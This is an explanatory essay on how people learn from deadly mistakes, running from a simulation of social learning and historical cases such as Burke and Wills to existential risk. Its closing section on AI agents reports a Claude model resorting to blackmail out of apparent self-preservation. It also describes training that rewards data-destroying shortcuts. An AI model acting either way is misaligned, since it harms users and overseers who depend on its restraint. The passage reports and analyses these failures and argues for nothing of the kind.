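Some harms go unreported because nobody recognizes them. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* cites evidence that cyanide can impair children's thinking even if they never develop konzo. This is harder for parents to notice than a child losing the ability to walk, because they can't easily tell whether the child would have learned faster on a different diet, especially if all the neighbors' children eat the same food.

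Other harms are too rare for a small community to learn from. If something kills one person in 10,000 each year, a village of 200 people will have a death about once every 50 years. Few people will see two, and a single death is hard to tell from bad luck. A country of 10 million would have about 1,000 such deaths a year, so larger populations can learn more if they keep records and compare them. But if a danger kills everyone who encounters it, outsiders have to work out what happened without any survivors to ask.

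## Which mechanism does most of the work in humans

Suppose that 1,000 children each come across something deadly. Inherited caution keeps 900 of them away, and warnings stop 90 of the other 100. The last ten go ahead, but nine are lucky, because an adult steps in or the harm turns out to be slight. One child dies. If any one of these protections had been missing, ten would have died.

In this made-up example, losing one of the three protections leads to nine more deaths, but the three together prevent 999. Those 999 lives can't be divided fairly among the protections. It makes more sense to ask what happens to people when one protection is missing, and that depends on the danger.

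### A simulation of inherited and social caution

*Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments* (Lindström, Selbing and Olsson, 2016) addresses this question with a simulation of 100 agents. At each step, every agent chose one of ten options, such as foods or feeding places, and each option gave between 0 and 20 points. Up to seven of the options were also dangerous. An agent that chose a dangerous option died half the time and otherwise collected the points as usual.

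An agent on its own could never learn which options were dangerous, because when it survived one, it learned only how much reward that option gave. With seven dangerous options, a newborn that chose at random had a 35 percent chance of dying on its first move.

Agents could get help in three ways. They could inherit ten numbers, one for each option, that made them more or less likely to choose it. They could watch one randomly chosen agent at each step and learn from its result as if it were their own. Or they could receive at birth everything their parent had learned about the options. If an agent saw another die, it treated the result as a loss of 1,000 points. It moved its estimate 30 percent of the way towards each new result, so an option it had valued at 10 points dropped to

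10 + 0.3 × (−1,000 − 10) = −293

After that, it would practically never choose the option.

When agents died, the survivors' offspring replaced them, and survivors with more points were more likely to reproduce. Mutations occasionally changed the inherited numbers or switched a form of social learning on or off. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, and the researchers repeated the main simulations 100 times.

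Inherited preferences sharply reduced deaths but also reduced the points agents collected. Agents born with strong preferences stuck to a few options and missed better ones when the payoffs changed. Mahajan and Seymour cite theoretical work that finds a similar trade-off in other kinds of learner, where stricter safety limits slow learning about rewards.

The inherited caution worked largely through attraction. As the number of dangerous options rose, agents evolved a stronger liking for the few safe ones. Their inborn dislikes were about equally strong at every level of danger, even when nothing was dangerous. An animal born with a taste for one kind of safe leaf likewise avoids poisonous leaves without being able to recognize them.

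Learning from parents alone could not teach agents which options were deadly. Agents killed by an option could not warn their children, and parents that survived one remembered only the points it earned. Children still benefited from their parents' habits, because a parent that had chosen a deadly option ten times had only about a one-in-1,000 chance of surviving. Learning from parents was fairly successful even without watching others when payoffs stayed the same and agents had no inherited preferences.

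Agents that combined both forms of social learning could see a death and pass the warning to their offspring. They tended to do best when payoffs kept changing. But when payoffs and dangers stayed the same and preferences could evolve, they did not consistently outcompete agents that learned alone, because inherited preferences already kept those agents away from the deadly options.

The researchers then let the danger move between options with a probability of 0.001 per step, or about once every 1,000 steps. Agents also had a 2 percent chance per step of dying from other causes, so the danger moved about once every 20 average lifetimes or more. Combined social learning dominated, and inherited preferences made little difference. These runs had only one dangerous option, because populations collapsed when there were more. Lindström and colleagues don't explain the collapses, but one plausible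 reason is that agents had learned to prefer the same few options, so many died at once when one of those became deadly.

Lindström and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation favors social learning. Copying takes no time and is never wrong, and a parent passes on all its knowledge instantly. Observers also see at once which option killed someone, which rules out slow poisons. But the simulation leaves out most of what makes a human childhood forgiving. Dangerous options never cause a minor injury that could serve as a warning, and no adult limits what a newborn can choose. The results help compare inherited caution with social learning, but they don't show how much either matters relative to forgiving surroundings.

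### People without local knowledge

In August 1860, a lavishly equipped expedition led by Robert O'Hara Burke left Melbourne to cross Australia from south to north. Burke reached the far north with William Wills, John King and Charles Gray. Gray died on the way back. The other three returned to their depot at Cooper Creek about nine hours after the men waiting there had given up and left, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills*.

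The Yandruwandha people along the creek gave them fish and a bread made from nardoo, a fern with hard, seed-like spore cases. Nardoo contains an enzyme that deprives the body of vitamin B1, and people in the region made it edible by pounding, rinsing and baking it. The anthropologist Philip Clarke tells the story in a chapter reprinted in the Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association's *The Yarli Project 2* (2023). The explorers ate the bread without learning how to prepare it, and at first they didn't even know which plant it came from. On May 17, 1861, King spotted nardoo on the ground, and the three men thought they could feed themselves until help arrived.

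Burke, Wills and King gathered and pounded nardoo for weeks and grew weaker. The nardoo satisfied their appetite, so they had no hunger to warn them. Wills wrote in his journal that "starvation on nardoo is by no means very unpleasant", except for the weakness. By mid-June he was wondering whether to eat less of it. He and Burke were dead by about the end of the month. King joined the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a rescue party arrived in September. He survived with permanent nerve damage.

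According to the museum, Burke and Wills ate nardoo raw, but Wills's journal often mentions pounding it. The explorers may have copied the step that was easiest to see and missed the ones that removed the poison.

Two other members of the same expedition had done better with the same plant. They got lost in late 1860, and their Aboriginal guide, Dick, left them with local people and went for help. The two men lived for weeks on small amounts of nardoo flour, and both survived. The comparison is imperfect because Burke's party was already exhausted and underfed when it began to depend on nardoo. But nobody in either group had an inherited fear of nardoo, and the men who stayed with people who knew the plant fared much better.

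Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, call such cases "the lost European explorer experiment". Their main example is Sir John Franklin's British expedition, which became trapped in the ice at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic in 1846. Everyone died, although the expedition had two ships, a large library and food for three years. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived there for centuries. When the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island in the early 1900s, he asked the Netsilik to teach him to make fur clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived. Amundsen also had far fewer men to feed, so better knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

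Local people can lose the knowledge too. In the 1820s, an epidemic apparently killed the older members of an isolated group of Inuit in northwest Greenland. The survivors remembered kayaks, fishing spears and bows but didn't know how to make them. Their population shrank until about 1862, when Inuit from Baffin Island brought the skills back. Boyd and colleagues conclude that intelligence alone isn't enough to survive in such a place. The evidence for that is strong, but most of it concerns finding food and keeping warm. Someone who starves because they can't hunt seals hasn't made a deadly mistake while exploring. The nardoo case fits the question better, because the explorers tried a food that harmed them.

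### Knowledge from the wrong place

Knowledge gained in one place can be worse than none in another, because it makes people confident. Between November 2025 and March 2026, doctors in northern California reported 39 suspected poisonings from mushrooms that destroy the liver. *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings* (Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the patients died and three needed liver transplants. The state's poison control system typically receives reports of fewer than five suspected cases a year.

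Many of the patients had gathered similar-looking mushrooms in other countries. One 49-year-old man died after eating mushrooms like those he had eaten in Mexico. Neophobia couldn't protect him, because he had no reason to think the food was new. The death cap, one of the two species involved, had also come to the United States from Europe, probably in contaminated soil.

The first symptoms often appear more than six hours after the meal, when a whole family may already have eaten. *Medical error in treatment of Amanita phalloides poisoning in pre-hospital care* (Smędra, Wochna and colleagues, 2022) describes similar poisonings among refugees in western and northern Europe. Some of the refugees had eaten wild mushrooms because they were poor, so misplaced confidence isn't the only cause.

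Heavy rain had also produced unusually large numbers of the mushrooms in California, and Brandecker and colleagues don't report how many people ate wild mushrooms safely. So the outbreak shows that cultural knowledge can fail without warning when someone moves, but not how much riskier foraging is for people who learned it abroad. Officials responded by adding new knowledge, with posters in the patients' languages.

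### Dangers too new for an inherited fear

Cars are a test of how people respond to a deadly danger they have no specific inherited fear of. *Imprint of ancestral and modern threats in human mind* cites a World Health Organization estimate that road accidents killed about 1.19 million people in 2023. Snakes kill about 125,000 people a year, according to *Why Are Some Snakes More Terrifying and What Is Behind the Fear?*. Yet *Human emotional evaluation of ancestral and modern threats* (Peléšková, Polák and colleagues, 2024) cites surveys that found a phobia of snakes in 2.6 percent of people and of driving in 1.1 percent. Phobias of electrical outlets are also rare.

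Phobias are a poor measure of ordinary caution, however. Peléšková and colleagues asked 660 Czech speakers to rate short descriptions of dangerous situations. Frightening modern ones, such as car accidents and electrical hazards, scored 4.8 out of 7 for fear, while snakes and heights scored 4.3. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a driver losing consciousness is a more immediate threat than a snake near a tent. *Subjective and psychophysiological response to pictures of ancestral and modern threats* (Štolhoferová, Hladíková and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in the skin's electrical resistance as 119 people looked at photographs. People reacted most often to heights, then to snakes, guns and scenes of airborne disease. The paper describes the advantage for ancient threats as slight.

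Phobias of some modern things are common. *Frequency of and sex distribution in specific phobia subtypes* (Veale, Beeson and Papageorgiou, 2025) cites a survey that found a phobia of flying in 2.9 percent of people, but of traveling by bus, car or train in only 0.7 percent. Flying may frighten people partly because it involves heights and enclosed spaces.

People can fear a new danger when they understand it, but a toddler at the curb doesn't understand traffic. Adults hold the child's hand and later teach the child to look both ways, while engineers build sidewalks and crossings. These measures work for most people, but at the 2023 rate, about one person in 100 would die on the road over a 70-year life. Many of those deaths are due to somebody else's mistake.

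The early deaths of people born unable to feel pain suggest that lacking an inherited protection against many dangers is much worse than lacking a fear of cars.

### Children without a forgiving world

Young children would not stay safe for long if their surroundings stopped being forgiving. In the experiment by Karasik and her coauthors, new walkers stepped off a 90-centimeter drop on 30 percent of trials despite their mothers' warnings. If each drop carried the same risk, an infant with nobody there to catch them would have only about a 3 percent chance of encountering ten such drops without falling.

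Neither inherited caution nor advice was enough to keep young children safe. Children depend less on safe surroundings as they get older, though even adults need guardrails and circuit breakers.

### Which protection works against which danger

The table puts these cases together with the earlier evidence on infants' falls, snake fear and manioc.

| Type of danger | Example | What mainly protects people | How well it works |
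|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | An infant's falls on the living room floor | Small, padded bodies and safe surroundings | Very well. Serious injuries are rare. |
| Ancient and deadly | Snakes | An inherited readiness to fear them, along with other people's reactions and warnings | Fairly well, but snakebites still kill about 125,000 people a year. |
| Slow or hidden | Poisons in manioc and nardoo | Recipes that people copy from each other | Well where people follow the whole recipe. Newcomers and hungry people may not. |
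| New and deadly | Cars | Supervision, teaching, rules and safer roads | Only partly. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year. |

The last column compares results, not the strength of each protection. Snakes may kill fewer people than cars simply because most people meet fewer snakes.

### Three possible rankings

The number of mistakes children survive is one reason to rank the forgiving world first. An infant may fall 100 times a day, and neither evolution nor a parent could provide a separate warning for every way to lose balance. Even among the Hiwi foragers, the earlier estimate was about one fatal accident for every 900,000 new things a child tried. But that estimate leaves out any experiments that fear or adults prevented. Adults also need knowledge they learned from other people to make a place safe for children.

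The best argument that inheritance protects humans most comes from other animals. They rely mainly on inborn knowledge and their own experience, and many of them survive. Volk and Atkinson found that children in hunter-gatherer and historical populations died about as often as young Old World monkeys, which have far less culture to help them. If culture were the main protection, one might expect the children to have been much safer. But disease killed most of the children who died, which weakens this argument. People also live in many places where their inherited abilities alone would not keep them alive.

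Boyd and colleagues argue that culture matters most, because humans spread from the tropics to the Arctic within tens of thousands of years with only a small contribution from local genetic change. People couldn't rely on fears that evolved in Africa to judge which sea ice would hold their weight. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker and the anthropologist John Tooby give more credit to general intelligence, which lets people reason about causes and invent solutions, with learning from others as an important aid. Reasoning helps with dangers that people can understand, such as a fallen power line. But it didn't save Burke and Wills, who saw that something was wrong and couldn't work out the cause in time.

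A forgiving world is probably the main reason people learn safely when their mistakes are ordinary, but not when the mistakes could kill them. Adults avoid deadly dangers mostly through what they have learned from others, especially when the danger is new, local or slow to show itself. Inherited caution matters most for a few ancient dangers, and the inherited capacity for pain matters for many injuries. Infants are protected mainly by adults' control of their surroundings, which combines a forgiving world with cultural knowledge. This ranking is a judgment from uneven evidence, since nobody has measured all three protections in the same people.

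The protections also depend on each other. Because most mistakes do little harm, a child can discover most things without inborn instructions or a parent's guidance. If every mistake were deadly, the child would need almost complete instructions from birth, and the simulation suggests that strong inborn preferences make it harder to find anything better.

Inherited caution and cultural knowledge grew out of losses that other people survived. They can build up even where individuals face great danger, as long as the group survives.

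## When the mistake would end the whole civilization

Suppose 10,000 foragers each try a different unfamiliar plant, and each has a 1 percent chance of dying. About 100 die, and together the survivors now know which plants to avoid and roughly how dangerous it is to try a new one.

Now suppose the same 10,000 people are a whole civilization, and they take a single gamble with a 1 percent chance of killing them all. The average number of deaths is still 100, but there is a 99 percent chance that nobody dies.

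The foragers also learn much more. The number of deaths among them will almost always be between 70 and 130, so the survivors can estimate the risk quite accurately. If the civilization's gamble fails, nobody is left to learn from it, and even if it succeeds, people learn very little. Someone who had thought the risk was equally likely to be 1 percent or zero would lower the probability that it was 1 percent only from 50 percent to 49.7 percent.

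The foragers are safe as a group because their mistakes are separate. Mistakes stop being separate when everyone follows the same bad rule, or when one person's action affects everybody. Ten thousand copies of one AI system facing the same choice might be more like one learner than 10,000.

### Who is left to learn

All three protections work only if a larger group survives the mistake. A forager who breaks a leg can recover because companions bring food, but a whole civilization would have no one outside it to help. Inherited caution and warnings also need survivors to pass them on.

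Groups of people have often disappeared while others survived. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used ethnographers' reports from New Guinea to estimate that between about 2 and 31 percent of groups disappeared per generation, depending on the region. At 10 percent per generation, a group would have about a 12 percent chance of lasting 20 generations, or roughly 500 years.

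But "extinction" here usually meant that a group broke up after losing a war. Many of its members survived and went to live with friends and relatives elsewhere, taking what they knew with them. Neighboring groups could also see which groups had done well and copy them. After a worldwide collapse, there would be no neighbors to take people in or learn from what had happened.

This kind of learning is also slow. Soltis and colleagues estimated that a custom that helps groups survive would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread by this route. Nuclear weapons went from a theoretical possibility to a worldwide danger within a few decades.

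### Acting without a trial run

People have already had to decide whether to do things that might have harmed the whole world, without being able to try them safely first.

Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists in the American bomb project considered whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy if they collide hard enough to react. If a bomb heated the air enough to start those reactions, they might heat the surrounding air enough to react too, and the burning could spread around the world. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the physicists had ruled this out by the time Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the test would wipe out life on Earth.

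The physicists set out the calculation in a report the following year. The fire can spread only if the reactions in each new region of air produce more energy than the region loses. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which radiate energy that escapes because air is transparent. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists assumed the worst. They supposed, for example, that the nuclei react whenever they touch, and that the energy stays where the reaction releases it. Even so, the losses were always greater than the gains.

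The margin shrank as the temperature rose, and at the highest temperatures the physicists considered, the losses were less than three times the gains. Reaching those temperatures in a large enough volume of air would have taken a bomb far bigger than any then planned. The physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the fire to spread, but they wanted further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

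This was a good way to handle a danger that nobody could test directly. But its safety depended on the physicists calculating correctly and thinking of every important effect. Nine years later, their successors got a different calculation badly wrong.

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The explosion was equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT, about twice what the designers had predicted. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014) calls the result the largest nuclear contamination accident in American history.

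Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that reactions in lithium-7, one ingredient of the fuel, added little to the explosion. They reject the usual explanation, which is that the designers treated lithium-7 as almost inert when fast neutrons can split it and produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that feeds the explosion. Bates and Chadwick work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and they and their colleagues got this result by running the laboratory's modern computer codes. Scientists at the Livermore laboratory checked it with their own codes and got similar results.

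People had good reason to believe the story. Los Alamos scientists knew little about lithium-7 before the test, and by July 1954 their estimate of how readily it produces tritium had risen more than sixfold. The explanation appeared in popular histories and in the laboratory's own documents. Bates and Chadwick suspect the designers misjudged how materials behave under extreme conditions, but say the real reason may never be fully understood.

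So thousands of experts can witness a mistake and still draw the wrong lesson from it for decades. The designers could at least see that their prediction had failed and be more careful the next time. If the atmosphere calculation had been wrong, no one would have survived to correct it. A twofold error in predicting a bomb's power is a good reason to want a very wide safety margin when a mistake would be final. It doesn't translate directly into a twofold error about burning nitrogen, though, especially since the earlier physicists had made such pessimistic assumptions.

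The ozone layer is a more worrying case because for decades nobody calculated the risk. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans because they were stable and seemed harmless. Sunlight breaks CFCs apart high in the atmosphere, and the chlorine they release destroys the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light.

Scientists warned of the danger in the early 1970s. But as the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen recalled in *Emission to kill* (2001), they greatly underestimated the problem until 1985, when British researchers reported that ozone over Antarctica was disappearing rapidly every spring. Nobody had expected the worst damage to appear so far from where people were releasing CFCs. Governments then agreed to end CFC production, and richer countries had largely done so by 1996.

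In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (1995), Crutzen argued that things would have been far worse if industry had used bromine, which destroys ozone much more efficiently, instead of chlorine. Mother Jones' *Our Lucky Ozone Escape* (2010) describes the likely result as an ozone hole that could have covered the globe by the 1970s, before anybody understood the problem. Manufacturers had not chosen chlorine to protect the ozone layer. In *The stratospheric ozone hole* (1997), Crutzen concluded that humanity had been "very lucky".

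A worldwide ozone hole would have damaged crops and might have killed many of the tiny organisms at the base of the ocean food chain. It might not have ended civilization, and people could still have stopped producing the chemicals once they understood the cause. NASA Earth Observatory's *What Might Have Been* describes a simulation by Paul Newman and colleagues of a world that never regulated CFCs, with emissions growing by 3 percent a year. By 2065, the simulated world had lost about two-thirds of its ozone. People had decades to notice the damage from chlorine and respond, but they would have had much less time with bromine.

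### Whether survival shows that the world is forgiving

Humanity has survived everything it has tried so far, but that doesn't show that the world is forgiving on the largest scale, because nobody could look back on a history in which humanity had died out. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record is misleading because it leaves out the worst catastrophes.

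Let P be the chance that a certain catastrophe happened in the past, and Q the chance that humans would have survived it. Someone who is alive today should put the chance that it happened at

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose the catastrophe is an enormous volcanic eruption, with a probability P = 0.5 of happening and a probability Q = 0.1 that people survive it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have the eruption, and people survive on only 50 of those. Adding the 500 planets that had no eruption gives 550 planets with people on them, of which only 50, or about 9 percent, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who judged the danger from their own planets' histories would on average underestimate its probability by a factor of about 5.5. If nobody could survive the eruption, no planet with people on it would have one in its past, however common eruptions were.

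Ćirković and colleagues apply this mainly to natural dangers such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, but one of their examples concerns physics experiments. In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon with far more energy for billions of years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues reply that nobody could make this argument unless the Earth had survived. They prefer evidence that doesn't depend on our survival, such as a study of when planets form. If catastrophes that destroy space itself were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. The study put the chance of such a catastrophe at less than one in a billion per year.

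Other people have extended the argument to human mistakes. A forum post, *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, summarizes this version before arguing against it. Even if humanity blew itself up in the 1960s in 99 percent of possible worlds, we would still find ourselves in one where it hadn't, so our survival supposedly tells us nothing about how dangerous the Cold War was.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that the historical record is biased in this way. Survivors won't find the deadliest catastrophes in their past, but their long survival is itself evidence that such catastrophes are rare, and these two effects cancel out.

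The original planet example fixed the chance of an eruption at 50 percent. In real life people don't know the chance, which is why they look at the record. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous planets, where the chance is 50 percent, and 1,000 safer ones, where it is 10 percent. As before, people have a one-in-ten chance of surviving an eruption.

| Type of planet | No eruption | Eruption with survivors | Eruption without survivors |
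|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| Safer | 900 | 10 | 90 |

How deadly the eruptions are makes no difference to what survivors should believe about how often they happen. Someone whose planet has had no eruption could be on any of 1,400 planets, of which 500 are dangerous, so the chance that theirs is dangerous is about 36 percent. That chance would be the same if eruptions never killed everybody, because the column for planets without eruptions would not change. For someone whose planet has had an eruption, the odds are five to one that the planet is dangerous. If everyone survived, the numbers would be 500 and 100 instead of 50 and 10, and the odds would still be five to one.

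A more general model in the *Anthropic Shadow* paper has the same feature. It covers a series of possible disasters, with every combination of frequency and deadliness equally likely at the start. Deadliness appears in its formula only as a separate factor, so it cancels out when one estimates how often disasters happen. The model therefore seems to support the paper's critics.

The anthropic shadow returns only if observers treat their own survival as a given and refuse to learn from it. They would then compare only the surviving planets of each type. About 91 percent of the surviving dangerous planets have had no eruption, compared with 99 percent of the surviving safer ones, so a record without eruptions would hardly help observers tell which type they live on.

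The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad example shows what is wrong with this. Fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed any other outcome, but should still suspect that they missed on purpose. Survival is good evidence for one explanation over another when the first makes survival much more likely.

Some defenders appeal to rules for reasoning about one's own place among all observers, such as the self-sampling assumption (the "SSA" in the forum post's title). Under this rule, people reason as if they had been picked at random from a suitable group of observers. The post applies the rule to the Cold War, starting with even odds between a world with a 99 percent chance of nuclear extinction and one with a 10 percent chance. After humanity survives, the chance that the world was the more dangerous kind falls to about 1.1 percent. Defenders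 can still argue for the shadow by supposing that there are a great many inhabited planets and counting only observers in a position like ours, but it is hard to justify excluding everyone else.

Another forum post, *Anthropically Blind*, argues that believing in the shadow is inconsistent on reflection, because someone about to live through a dangerous period would want their later self to treat survival as evidence of safety. A commenter points out a gap in this argument, which is that people born after the Cold War never had the chance to make such a plan.

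The critics seem to be right that survival is evidence that the world is forgiving. But it is weaker evidence than it feels, because a short record without catastrophe can't rule out a small risk. This limit has nothing to do with observers. Humanity has existed for roughly 300,000 years and has had nuclear weapons for 81 years. The survival formula gives the chance of surviving each period at different levels of risk.

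| Risk of extinction per year | Chance of surviving 81 years | Chance of surviving 300,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1.6 percent | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100 | 44 percent | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 92 percent | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9 percent | 5 percent |

Humanity's long record of survival is good evidence that the natural risk of extinction is well below 1 in 1,000 per year. Its short record of surviving with nuclear weapons is good evidence against a yearly risk of 1 in 20 from those weapons, but not against 1 in 100. At 1 in 100 per year, humanity would have only about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century.

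Neither record is much evidence about actions that nobody has taken before. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) suggests that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a surprisingly small human action could trigger it. This suggestion partly depends on the anthropic shadow, which Turchin accepts. But even without the shadow, a planet that has survived everything nature has done to it can still be vulnerable to something new, such as CFCs, which no natural process had ever put into the upper atmosphere in large amounts.

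### The vulnerable world hypothesis

One speculative explanation for humanity's survival is that it has been hard for any one person or small group to bring catastrophe on everyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if that were no longer hard.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, but it keeps drawing and can't put a ball back.

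Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, at some point it will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop small groups from doing illegal things, the world can't reliably solve its most serious problems of cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that at least a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

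Bostrom's best-known example is "easy nukes". Making a nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Physicists didn't know in advance that this would be so. Suppose instead that anybody could make a bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery. If a million people had the skill to do it, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using a bomb in any given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be

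1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

A single bomb wouldn't destroy civilization, but attacks would continue year after year, and preventing them would require stopping nearly everyone who might try. The same world could be forgiving of almost everything else people did.

Other black balls wouldn't require malice. A new weapon might give powerful states a strong reason to strike first. A technology might tempt millions of people to each do a little damage that adds up to a disaster. Or a technology might have a hidden danger that nobody discovers until it's too late. The last case is closest to the problem of exploration, since the people involved would only be trying something useful, as the makers of CFCs were.

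Bostrom counts a disaster as "devastation" if it kills at least 15 percent of the world's population, or cuts world economic output by more than half for more than a decade. The survivors might still recover and learn from such a disaster, so the hypothesis could be true even if civilization never faced a danger that would leave nobody to learn.

Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true. He mostly considers what would help if it were, and concludes that the world might need much stronger global government and extremely effective policing, perhaps including constant surveillance of everyone.

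One objection is that the urn makes inventions look too independent. New technologies can protect people from old ones, as a vaccine does against a disease that air travel helps spread. Whether a ball is black therefore depends partly on which balls people have already drawn. This makes the order of inventions important, and slowing one technology while speeding up another could make the world safer without universal surveillance. The hypothesis could still be true, because a defense might come too late or might not exist.

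The hypothesis is also hard to test. "At some point" has no deadline, so a thousand years without a disaster wouldn't disprove it. The lack of a black ball so far is weak evidence, for the same reason the short nuclear record is. If one invention in 1,000 were a black ball, humanity would have about a 90 percent chance of getting through 100 inventions without one.

The most serious objection is that the remedy, a world government that could watch everybody, could also keep itself in power forever. Bostrom acknowledges this danger. Such a government might itself be a trap in the sense used here. It would also leave no independent groups to try a different approach, so its mistakes would affect everybody. The proposal protects people from the worst actions of individuals by making them more dependent on the judgment of one institution.

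### Whether this rules out trial and error

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity can't use trial and error to deal with existential catastrophes, which permanently destroy its long-term potential. People usually learn to manage a danger by suffering from it first, as when a city writes a fire code after a fire. But an existential catastrophe allows no second attempt, so humanity has to foresee the danger and act before there is any example to learn from.

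In Ord's personal judgment, the total risk of such a catastrophe over the next hundred years is about one in six. If the risk stayed that high every century, humanity would have about a 16 percent chance of lasting ten centuries. For the reasons above, it could never learn the true risk by counting its own failures.

The argument about second attempts is correct almost by definition, since no one can learn from a catastrophe that ends civilization. But people can still learn from experiments on smaller parts of the problem. Chemists can study in a laboratory how bromine destroys ozone, and physicists can fire particles at nitrogen without igniting the atmosphere. Much of the foresight that Ord recommends comes from trial and error on a scale small enough to be safe.

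It is hard to predict the result of a large action from small experiments. The designers of Castle Bravo had years of experiments and an earlier hydrogen bomb test to learn from, and they were still wrong about its yield by a factor of two. Small tests help most when people understand why the results should hold at a larger scale. Researchers disagree about whether small AI failures would give useful warning of a large one.

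Critics can also point out that most disasters, even very large ones, leave survivors. After a nuclear war or a pandemic that killed most people, the rest might rebuild and be more careful. This is a good reason not to treat every global disaster as final, and it makes isolated communities and stored knowledge valuable. But the argument doesn't apply to the dangers Ord is most concerned about, from which there would be no recovery.

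Finally, people who rely on foresight can be too cautious. A civilization that refused all new technology would be like the forager who refuses all unfamiliar food. It would still be exposed to asteroids and supervolcanoes. But those dangers alone are a poor reason to hurry. At a natural extinction risk of 1 in 100,000 per year, waiting 50 years before taking a dangerous step would expose humanity to a risk of about 0.05 percent, much less than the 1 percent gamble at the start of this section. The stronger argument against waiting is that if the new technology could cure diseases, the delay would also do irreversible harm, because many people who might have been saved would die during those 50 years.

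## Where AI agents get their caution and how it has failed

An AI system that could end a civilization would need to be cautious beforehand, because nobody can learn from having ended one. Today's AI agents mostly do smaller things, such as repairing software, but their record shows where their caution comes from and how well it works. An agent here is a language model (a program trained on a large amount of text) with tools for actions such as running commands, sending messages or using websites.

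AI agents have rough counterparts to all three human protections. Developers train and test them in environments where failure does no lasting damage. The text they learn from contains much of what people have found out about danger. Training also gives them habits before release that work rather like inborn ones.

### Training with resets

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it with reinforcement learning. In each episode, the model attempts a task, such as fixing a program or buying a ticket on a practice website, and receives a score. When the episode ends, the system replaces the program or website with a fresh copy. Even if the model deleted every file, they are all back for the next attempt.

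The model explores in two ways. Within an episode, it tries something, reads the result, and tries something else. Its findings stay in the session's text and normally disappear when the session ends. Across episodes, training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that behavior that tended to earn high scores becomes more likely. After release, those numbers usually stay fixed. The agent still explores within each session, but with habits it picked up in training, where every session ended in a reset.

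A made-up example shows how this can go wrong. An agent is stuck on a task, and careful work succeeds 20 percent of the time. A shortcut succeeds 30 percent of the time, but it destroys somebody's data 5 percent of the time. If training gives 1 point for success and nothing for anything else, the shortcut earns 0.3 points on average and careful work earns 0.2, so the model learns to take the shortcut. If losing real data does as much harm as ten successes do good, the shortcut is actually worth

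0.3 − (0.05 × 10) = −0.2

Designers can subtract points for damage, but only if they anticipate the damage and find a way to detect it. The simulated robot that learned to walk best without a penalty for falling likewise never learned from damage, because it couldn't break.

Tests of finished agents often have this gap too. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, use the term "compliance bias" for an agent's incentive to go ahead when it lacks the information or permission to do so safely. One database test they describe compares only the final table with the correct one, so an agent that correctly guesses a record number scores the same as one that checked it. They also cite a finding that graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card number.

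Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian trace part of the problem to an earlier stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers and tend to prefer confident ones. The evidence they cite concerns models that give users the answers they want to hear. The same training could plausibly make agents act too readily, but that is harder to show.

### What agents inherit from human writing

A language model acquires cultural knowledge through text. People have written about poisonings, plane crashes, bank failures and deleted databases, usually because somebody survived to describe them. A model can learn from both the journal Wills kept while he starved on nardoo and the later explanation of what was wrong with his bread. A person could read only a tiny fraction of a large model's training text, so an agent may know about far more hazards than any single human adviser.

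This inheritance has the same weaknesses as the human kind. It leaves out harms that nobody noticed or lived to report. It also contains little about mistakes that only a fast, tireless software agent would make, because such agents are new.

Some of what AI learns from human writing is harmful. After Anthropic's language model, Claude, resorted to blackmail, the company concluded that the behavior originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic says that newer models no longer behave this way. If its explanation is right, Claude was imitating stories that people wrote partly as warnings about AI.

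### The habits an agent starts with

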